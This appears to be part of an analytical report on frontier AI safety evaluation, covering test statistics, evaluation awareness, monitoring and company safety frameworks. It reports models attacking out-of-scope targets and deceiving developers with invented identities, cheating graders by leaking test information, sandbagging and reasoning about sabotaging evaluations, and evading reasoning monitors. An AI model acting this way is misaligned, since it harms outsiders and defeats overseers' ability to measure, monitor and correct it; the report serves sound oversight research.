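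GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI generated 100 scenarios and set aside the ten that had most often produced such behaviour in early tests of Astra, leaving 90 to represent the full range. AISI ran each scenario five times, giving about 450 runs per model, or 500 if the headline rate includes the ten set aside. Astra therefore completed between 130 and 146 attacks, and Sol about 30. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. The gap between Astra and Sol is too wide to be plausibly due to chance.

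The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On the ten scenarios set aside, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra attacked in 4 of 49 runs. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs.

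The simulation shows that Astra will sometimes choose a serious attack that nobody requested, and it lets researchers compare models fairly on the same scenarios. It can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour. It also doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against OpenAI's finished product. Souly and colleagues think the missing safeguards would probably have blocked much of what they saw. But some runs ended while the model was still stuck at an early stage, so longer runs might have produced more complete attacks.

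Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, which may have made it more willing to attack. This weakens the evidence but doesn't invalidate it. Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated before attacking them, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has noted that a test is a simulation.

The rate also varies with the details of the test. In an earlier round of AISI's test, published by OpenAI, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when internet access was more explicitly forbidden. AISI made the simulation more realistic before the later round. The behaviour may not have been counted in exactly the same way in both rounds, but the 29.2% rate is not a fixed property of the model.

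Several other tests in OpenAI's system card rank the two models in the opposite order.

| Behaviour counted | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attack on a service planted in the test's infrastructure | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
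| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Severe misbehaviour in replayed coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

These results can all be correct because each test gives the model a different opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, so Astra may have learned to leave a test's own infrastructure alone but not to leave outside developers alone. OpenAI warns that zero attacks in its planted-service test don't establish that Astra would stay within every boundary. AISI's finding should carry more weight in a release decision than OpenAI's zero-attack result, since one repeatable route to serious harm remains dangerous however many other tests the model passes.

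The replayed coding work in the table is meant to estimate how often a model misbehaves in everyday use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as severe, for example because the model had used a credential without permission. That is rare, but at the same rate a million tasks would produce about 630 such flags.

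A clean result also covers only the behaviour tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed case of sabotage of AI safety research by the four earlier models tested. That finding does not show whether the same models would attack an outsider to finish a hacking exercise.

### Why a behaviour finding needs a different response

Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm, so when tests show that a model could be misused, its developer can respond by limiting who uses it. The developer can verify customers, reserve the most dangerous functions for vetted researchers and ban accounts that send suspicious requests. These measures don't change what the model can do, but they reduce the number of people with access who would abuse it.

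Vetting users does much less to address a finding about the model's own behaviour, because the user may have done nothing wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that models took unsanctioned action against real people in July 2026 during tests run by the staff of a government testing institute, who are about as trustworthy as users can be. To deal with this danger, a developer has to retrain the model, restrict what it can access, or monitor its actions closely enough to stop it in time.

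Clearer instructions reduce harmful actions but don't eliminate them. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

A sensible response to misuse can make a behaviour problem worse. Suppose a developer gives vetted security researchers a version of a model with fewer cyber classifiers, so that it stops refusing their legitimate work. The removed classifiers may also block attacks that the model starts by itself, so the researchers lose that protection. AISI's Astra test, with the classifiers off, is closer to their situation than to an ordinary customer's. A developer that gives this kind of access needs stronger isolation and monitoring to compensate.

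### When layers fail together

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. OpenAI counters cyber abuse with a combination of refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and offline abuse detection. How much these layers help depends on whether they fail for different reasons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts against three layers of safeguards, and that each layer misses 10% of them when tested alone. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that some attempts use a disguise that fools every layer at once, while each layer still misses 10% overall and misses on the other attempts remain independent.

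| Share of attempts that fool every layer at once | Attempts that get past all three, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | about 11 |
| 5% | about 50 |
| 10% | 100 |

In the last row, the second and third layers add no protection, although each would score the same as before when tested alone. Even if the layers share a weakness in only 1% of attempts, about eleven times as many attempts succeed as you would expect from multiplying the layers' separate failure rates. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce the eleven successes to ten. A developer therefore can't rely on multiplying the results of separate tests, and needs a red team to attack all the layers at once.

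Layers that protect against the model's own behaviour can also share a weakness. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is meant to catch misbehaviour that training failed to prevent. But if the model's reasoning wrongly treats its targets as simulated, that reasoning may also mislead the monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded after an earlier incident involving Mythos 5 that, for this reason, its offline monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour.

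A barrier that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning is less likely to fail when that reasoning does. If a test network has no route to the internet, the model can't reach a real maintainer, whether or not it believes the maintainer is real. Järviniemi and colleagues call for test environments that would prevent harm even if the model attempted it. However, Help Net Security reports that AISI, in its account of the Astra test, warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

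## What a test result can and cannot show

A safety test records what a model did on a few hundred or a few thousand occasions, but a release decision depends on what it will do on many millions of others. Part of the resulting uncertainty is statistical, and testers can calculate it in advance. The rest comes from weaknesses in the test, the model's own behaviour and the conditions in which testers work, and it is much harder to quantify.

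### How much a clean result establishes

Suppose a model has the same probability p of misbehaving on every run, and runs don't affect each other. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a tester would still see 300 clean runs about 4.9% of the time. After 300 clean runs, the tester can therefore say with roughly 95% confidence that p is below 1%, but can't claim a much lower limit with the same confidence. When n is large, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

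At a failure rate of 1%, a million similar uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true number could be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test result. Larger tests lower the bound slowly. According to OpenAI, in one of Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that bad data would do. That result is still consistent with up to 150 failures in a million. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 past coding tasks produced no flags at the highest severity level, which is consistent with up to about 55 flags in a million. If the monitor misses half of the behaviour it looks for, the bound on the behaviour itself is twice the bound on flags.

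To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. At $85 a run, roughly what AISI pays for a long simulated network attack, testing for that one failure would cost $255 million. No finite number of successful runs can show that the failure rate is zero, so a developer with a duty to eliminate a risk could never meet that duty with test results alone.

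The rule of three also assumes the runs are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose a tester's 300 runs cover 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model either always or never misbehaves in a given scenario. The tester then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10%. Apollo's 20,000 runs all used one simulated research task, so they provide little evidence of how Astra would behave in a different one.

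Failures in real use are linked in other ways. Attackers reuse the inputs that work, so one failure can become thousands. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Customers also make requests that nobody thought to sample. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

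### From a score to a probability

After a capability test passes or flags a model, the probability that the model is dangerous depends on how likely that was before the test, how often the test detects the capability when it is present, and how often it flags a model that doesn't have it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The test flags 80 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170). The other 830 models pass, including 20 dangerous ones, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If models hide the capability, or testers fail to draw it out, the test might detect only 40% of the dangerous models. Then 60 dangerous models pass along with 810 harmless ones, and a model that passes has a 6.9% chance of being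 dangerous.

| Chance of danger before the test | Share of dangerous models detected | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 18% | 89% |

The last row matters more with each generation of models. If the most capable models are as likely as not to have the capability, a pass on the better test still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that the model is dangerous. The same pass leaves a much smaller chance for a weaker model, which was less likely to have the capability before the test.

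If a model passes the better test twice, and the results are independent, the chance of danger in the 10% case falls to about 0.5%. As with layers of safeguards, a second test that shares the first one's weakness adds nothing.

These figures are invented, and developers don't have real ones. To measure how often a test detects help with biological weapons, they would need a set of models already proven to give that help, and harmless substitutes can't provide that proof. Developers therefore have to judge the detection rate from the ways the test might miss something.

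### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Tests most often miss an ability because of weak elicitation, which means the testers did not draw out everything the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that outside groups have used better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around a model) to bring out cyber abilities beyond those measured before release. OpenAI therefore calls its capability results for Astra a lower bound.

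Refusals can also hide ability, as Astra's biology results show. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people usually gain only by doing the work. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, which OpenAI uses as its threshold. Astra scored 63%, well below the threshold, but it had declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. If Astra had done as well on the declined questions as on the ones it answered, it would have scored about 86%, so the low raw score probably reflects its refusal training.

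A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. They also reproduce reasoning from a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The testers gave OpenAI's o3 questions from a dangerous-capability test and told it that doing well might lead to the removal of the knowledge being tested. The model's reasoning included speculation that this was a test of its alignment, and a question about whether it should sabotage its performance in order to get deployed. This doesn't prove that o3 underperformed, but it shows that a model's reasoning can include the idea of doing so.

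OpenAI has tested whether it could detect a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. It told Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model then read their reasoning to find the questions they had deliberately got wrong. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment doesn't show whether Astra would underperform unprompted, because OpenAI had told it to.

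### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Testers look for such behaviour partly by reading what a model writes while it thinks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". When Astra misbehaves, a monitor that reads its reasoning is therefore less likely to detect it than it would be with GPT-5.6 Sol.

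One reason is that Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. It also has more control over what it does write. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. AISI separately measured the length of mathematics problems that models can solve half the time without written reasoning. It was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

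The *Safety overview* adds that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. That is a fair caveat for the evasion results, but the system card also reports a decline under ordinary conditions. Other results are more encouraging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted service, a monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack. Astra also failed to hide long calculations from this kind of monitor. Underperformance is harder to catch because it involves no incriminating action, and a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other.

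### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models could tell evaluation transcripts from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Its main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

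The researchers asked the models directly whether an interaction was a test, so they measured the ability to recognise one. A model with this ability may never consider the question while working, or may consider it without changing its behaviour. The scores also depend on the method. About 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts was due to which model had written them, enough to change the ranking of the models being compared.

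A model that recognises a test may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, which hides a danger, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake, which exaggerates one. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that evaluators should report how models interpret a test, because different interpretations affect behaviour differently and a single overall rate of awareness hides those differences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. The experiments also directly manipulated the signals of awareness inside models. If this becomes reliable, testers could compare how a model behaves with and without the suspicion that it is being tested.

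For now, most developers count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at its maximum reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo found that Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment, because of Astra's awareness of being tested and the short time Apollo had for testing.

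OpenAI tried to correct for this problem in its replay of past coding work by removing every task in which either model mentioned that it might be being tested. Astra had done so in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. In the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. This makes it less likely that awareness of testing explains the improvement, but OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion. Li and colleagues treat written suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

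### Saturated tests

Astra exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for its "High" level of biological capability, which covers models that could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. On virology questions, Astra scored 55.8%, while an expert at about the 80th percentile scored 31%. When a model already scores this far above experts, a further jump in its ability could go unnoticed.

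Developers can write harder tests, but a harder test may measure something different. For its higher "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert create a new threat, OpenAI is retiring two of its three older tests and has added three new ones, leaving four. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. These tests cover narrow design problems, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, so the results are reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI is right that such problems are what limit an attacker.

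### One evaluation with three results

Even a test that is hard enough can produce very different results under different scoring rules. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

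| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Cheating doesn't demonstrate the skill the task is meant to measure, so METR normally counts it as a failure. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, in which case counting every one as a failure understates its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that Sol would have either failed or succeeded without cheating, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

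Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A result of 270 hours would put it far beyond both. If a developer had set 40 hours as the threshold for adding protections, the scoring rule would have determined whether Sol needed them.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement about the model's general level of capability that the time-horizon test couldn't confirm.

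METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and concealment, it could probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released ten weeks later, misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's tests and was harder to monitor. Better training could explain the drop in misbehaviour, and nothing OpenAI published shows that Astra was hiding misbehaviour during ordinary testing. But because Astra was also harder to monitor, its good results are harder to interpret than the same results from a model with readable reasoning.

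### What outside testers can see

For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR far more access than customers get, including the final model, a second version it called "railfree", and the model's full written reasoning. However, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes the same warning. When a company holds this right, the public can't tell from the published evaluations whether the company has blocked a less favourable one.

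Testers often have less time than they would like. Apollo had three days with Astra, and fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. AISI could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring during long tasks. The reasoning summaries it received were also incomplete, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks, according to OpenAI.

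Short visits weaken a result in two ways. By the earlier arithmetic, a tester with time for 100 clean runs instead of 1,000 gets an upper bound of 3% instead of 0.3%. A rushed tester also has less opportunity to find the prompts and tools that bring out a hidden ability, which lowers the detection rate. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams frequently miss flaws when their access or resources are limited. The risk may still be high when such a team finds nothing.

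### False alarms

In the example of 1,000 models, more than half of the flags were false. Real tests can also overstate danger, such as when a model uses a shortcut to find the right multiple-choice answer. Undefended simulated networks and written biology tests leave out obstacles that a real attacker would face. In the 2025 laboratory trial, models that beat experts on written tests gave novices no measurable advantage on the core tasks.

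Some developers accept more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. When OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, for example, it assumes that the model knew every answer it withheld. This is a sensible way to calculate an upper bound, but quoting the resulting 90% as Astra's actual score overstates what OpenAI measured.

Critics of the biology tests argue that would-be attackers lack equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures, which a chatbot cannot provide, and that much of the knowledge the tests measure is already public. Bengio and colleagues agree that the information is available online, but say that models let novices find it and apply it to their own situation faster than a search engine does. They describe the evidence of real-world help as mixed, since one study found that models helped substantially with tasks that stand in for the steps of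 acquiring a weapon, while earlier studies found small effects or none. They conclude that it is unclear whether current tests underestimate or overestimate the risk.

The objection about public information is strongest against question sets that compare a model's score only with an expert's. A high score shows that the model can answer the questions, but not whether an attacker could have found the answers without it. The objection is much weaker against a controlled trial, because the comparison group can search the internet too. It is also weaker against questions like those from Gryphon Scientific, which chose answers that people know only from trying the procedure themselves. The argument about equipment and materials applies to every test of knowledge, however obscure the questions, but not to cyberattacks, which an AI agent can carry out itself.

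False alarms also do harm. Safeguards against biological misuse can get in the way of legitimate medical research, and limits on hacking skills hold back defenders. If a developer repeatedly raises alarms about harmless models, people may take its next alarm less seriously.

### The meaning of "cannot rule out"

Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find some. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI classed two of its products as "High" in biology that year while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence". OpenAI reached a similar position on Astra in September 2026 and noted that further laboratory trials might change the classification.

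Suppose a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if the chance of a dangerous capability is below 5%. In the earlier example, a pass on the better test leaves a 2.4% chance, so the developer can rule the capability out for this purpose. If hidden ability has lowered the test's detection rate, the same pass leaves a 6.9% chance, and the developer can't rule the capability out even though the model's score is identical. A flag leaves a 47% chance, which is well short of proof that the model has the capability. The developer can't rule out the capability in either of these last two cases, but should state which one applies because they may call for different precautions.

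A finding that tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability describes the state of the evidence after a serious attempt to test the model. A company that has run no tests can't rule out danger either, but it has learned nothing. The finding is informative when the same methods did rule out the capability in earlier models, since something must have changed. It is also provisional, because a larger trial or a harder test could settle the question either way. But once a model has demonstrated a dangerous capability, a later failure to reproduce it is a poor reason to think the capability is gone.

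How a company treats this finding affects how well it tests. If only proof of danger counts against a release, the easiest way to get approval is to run a short test with weak elicitation. If the company must add protections until it can rule the danger out, it benefits from better testing, because a weak test can't show that a harmless model is harmless.

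## How a test result becomes a trigger

A company that promises to act on its test results has to decide beforehand what will make it act. The trigger can be an amount of computing power, a level of ability, an amount of risk, or the decision of a named person or committee. Most company frameworks use a level of ability and let someone inside the company judge whether a model has reached it.

### What can serve as a trigger

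Training compute is the easiest trigger to check, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. But compute is only an input, and developers keep learning to build more capable models with the same amount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, both below a fixed threshold of 10^26. A company can also deliberately stay under the threshold by training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, or by using more computing power when the model is in use. Some models above the threshold will be harmless. These faults matter much less if crossing the threshold only obliges the company to test, since whether it has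 to mitigate can then depend on the results.

A capability threshold is closer to the danger, but someone has to turn a description of the ability into a test. A company that wants to avoid the trigger can make little effort to draw out the model's ability, read the description narrowly, or rewrite it. Honest developers struggle with this step too. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

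Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold accounts for factors such as how many people would misuse the model and how well its safeguards work. But nobody has records of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate their probability, so a company that wants to release a model can bring its estimate below the limit by changing one assumption. It can also choose a convenient baseline. If the limit applies to marginal risk, each dangerous model that a rival releases makes the next one look safer. Ten releases that each add slightly less than the limit can together add almost ten times the limit.

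A company can instead let a named person or committee decide. People can respond to something the thresholds don't cover and weigh evidence that doesn't fit into a score. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. But the people who make such judgements usually work for the company and may own shares in it. Executives can also overrule a committee or fail to tell it something important.

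### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed combining two of these triggers. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to set its capability thresholds. It would base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable.

In an example with invented numbers, a company decides that a model may add at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic biological attack. Its experts estimate that ten groups a year would make a serious attempt with the model's help, and that one in ten groups that succeeded in making a biological agent would cause a catastrophe with it. The model may then raise each group's chance of making the agent by at most 0.1 percentage points (10 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the experts had expected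 100 groups, the limit would be 0.01 percentage points.

No existing test can measure such a small effect, since even the largest laboratory trial with novices couldn't rule out a doubling of their success rate. So the experts would have to judge which score on some easier test corresponds to 0.1 points. The method still involves guesswork, but the company guesses before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can challenge each number separately.

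Later proposals differ on how much a company should fix in advance. In 2025, Campos and colleagues proposed that a company state its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, then choose measurable signs of danger and measurable signs that its safeguards work. Each level of danger would require a matching level of protection. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used this scheme as their benchmark in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They argue that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some risk through its choice of mitigations, but outsiders can't easily scrutinise that risk or notice when it rises.

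Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which mitigations will then be necessary. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. This leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic concedes that companies' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly.

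### How likely the danger has to be

A threshold defines the danger, but the company also needs to know how sure it must be that the model has reached it. A simple rule comes from comparing costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is present, H the expected harm if it is present, s the share of that harm that a mitigation prevents, and C the cost of the mitigation. On average, mitigating prevents harm worth p × s × H. This is more than the cost when

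p > C ÷ (s × H)

Suppose a set of safeguards costs $50 million, including lost legitimate business, and prevents 80% of the $5 billion in harm expected if the danger is real. The trigger is then a probability of $50 million divided by $4 billion, or 1.25%, far below "more likely than not". A company that waited until the danger was 50% likely would accept $2 billion of preventable expected harm to save $50 million.

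In the example of 1,000 models, a model that passed the better test still had a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. With these figures for cost and harm, that chance is high enough that the developer should still add the safeguards. After two independent passes, the chance fell to about 0.5%, which is too low to justify the cost of the safeguards.

The rule applies separately to each further measure. Suppose delaying the release would cost another $200 million and prevent a further 15% of the harm, or $750 million. The trigger for the delay is $200 million divided by $750 million, or about 27%. The developer should therefore add cheap safeguards on weak evidence but delay only on much stronger evidence. The rule does not require measures that cost more than the harm they prevent, so it supports a duty to reduce risk but not to eliminate it.

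The $5 billion, however, is a guess, and the trigger depends heavily on it.

| Expected harm if the danger is present | Probability at which the $50 million safeguards are worth their cost |
|---|---|
| $125 million | 50% |
| $500 million | 12.5% |
| $5 billion | 1.25% |
| $50 billion | 0.125% |

An expected harm of $5 billion might represent a 1% chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, and experts' estimates of that chance could easily differ by a factor of ten. The calculation also puts a price on deaths, which many people would reject. A company may also count only the harm it expects to pay for, and if that is a tenth of the damage, its trigger rises from 1.25% to 12.5%.

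The rule is still useful because it exposes the guess. A company that refuses to spend the $50 million when the danger is 5% likely is acting as though the expected harm were below $1.25 billion, and a regulator or board member can ask it to defend that figure. "More likely than not" would be the right standard only if the expected harm were about $125 million, which is very low for an event that could kill thousands of people.

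### Why the alert has to come early

Developers test at intervals, so a model can cross a threshold between two tests. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every four months and a developer tests every six. Ability then grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A model at half the critical level today would reach it in four months, two months before the next test. To avoid this, the developer needs to set an alert threshold at about 35% of the critical level (1 ÷ 2.8) and start preparing when a model reaches that threshold.

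The right alert level depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company tested every three months, the level could rise to about 59%. If it tested every six months but needed another three to build its safeguards, the level would have to fall to about 21%. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to two months, ability would grow eightfold between six-monthly tests, and the level would have to be 12.5%.

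Anthropic has tried to follow such rules. Its 2023 policy required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. After a year, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It also hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and dropped the fixed buffer because evaluation science wasn't advanced enough for confident predictions. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also requires an earlier alert.

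A fixed buffer would also have lasted less time as progress accelerated. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, which would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months. At double the rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold in a year and use up the buffer in less than five months, so a six-monthly test would come too late.

These calculations need a scale on which ability can double. Task length provides one for hacking and software, but nobody knows what 35% of the ability to help a novice make a virus would mean. In biology, a developer can instead use an easier task as the alert, or add protections before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) describes adding protections early as part of its standard practice. METR found that nine of the twelve company policies it compared specify how often the company will test. Outsiders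 need that information to judge whether an alert comes early enough.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. In a separate May 2026 document on new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. Axios reported in August that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the framework's terms may change.

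OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical threshold could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The death toll in this definition is far higher than the 50 deaths used in several US legal texts.

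When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The words "sufficiently minimize" give it further discretion. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer connection between tests and mitigations, but objects that the sections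 on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance and so are not much of a commitment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model externally. For levels concerning AI research, it has extended this review to large-scale internal use. The company also protects the model's weights to a standard that depends on the level.

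Version 3.1 added a governance section and, in some domains, Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new levels an improvement but calls the governance section thin. It notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

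### Anthropic's two sets of measures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Model's ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or better ones, including classifiers and vetting of exempt users | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
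| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Has enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the model will not do so |
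| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, and attempt ambitious security research | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the model itself |

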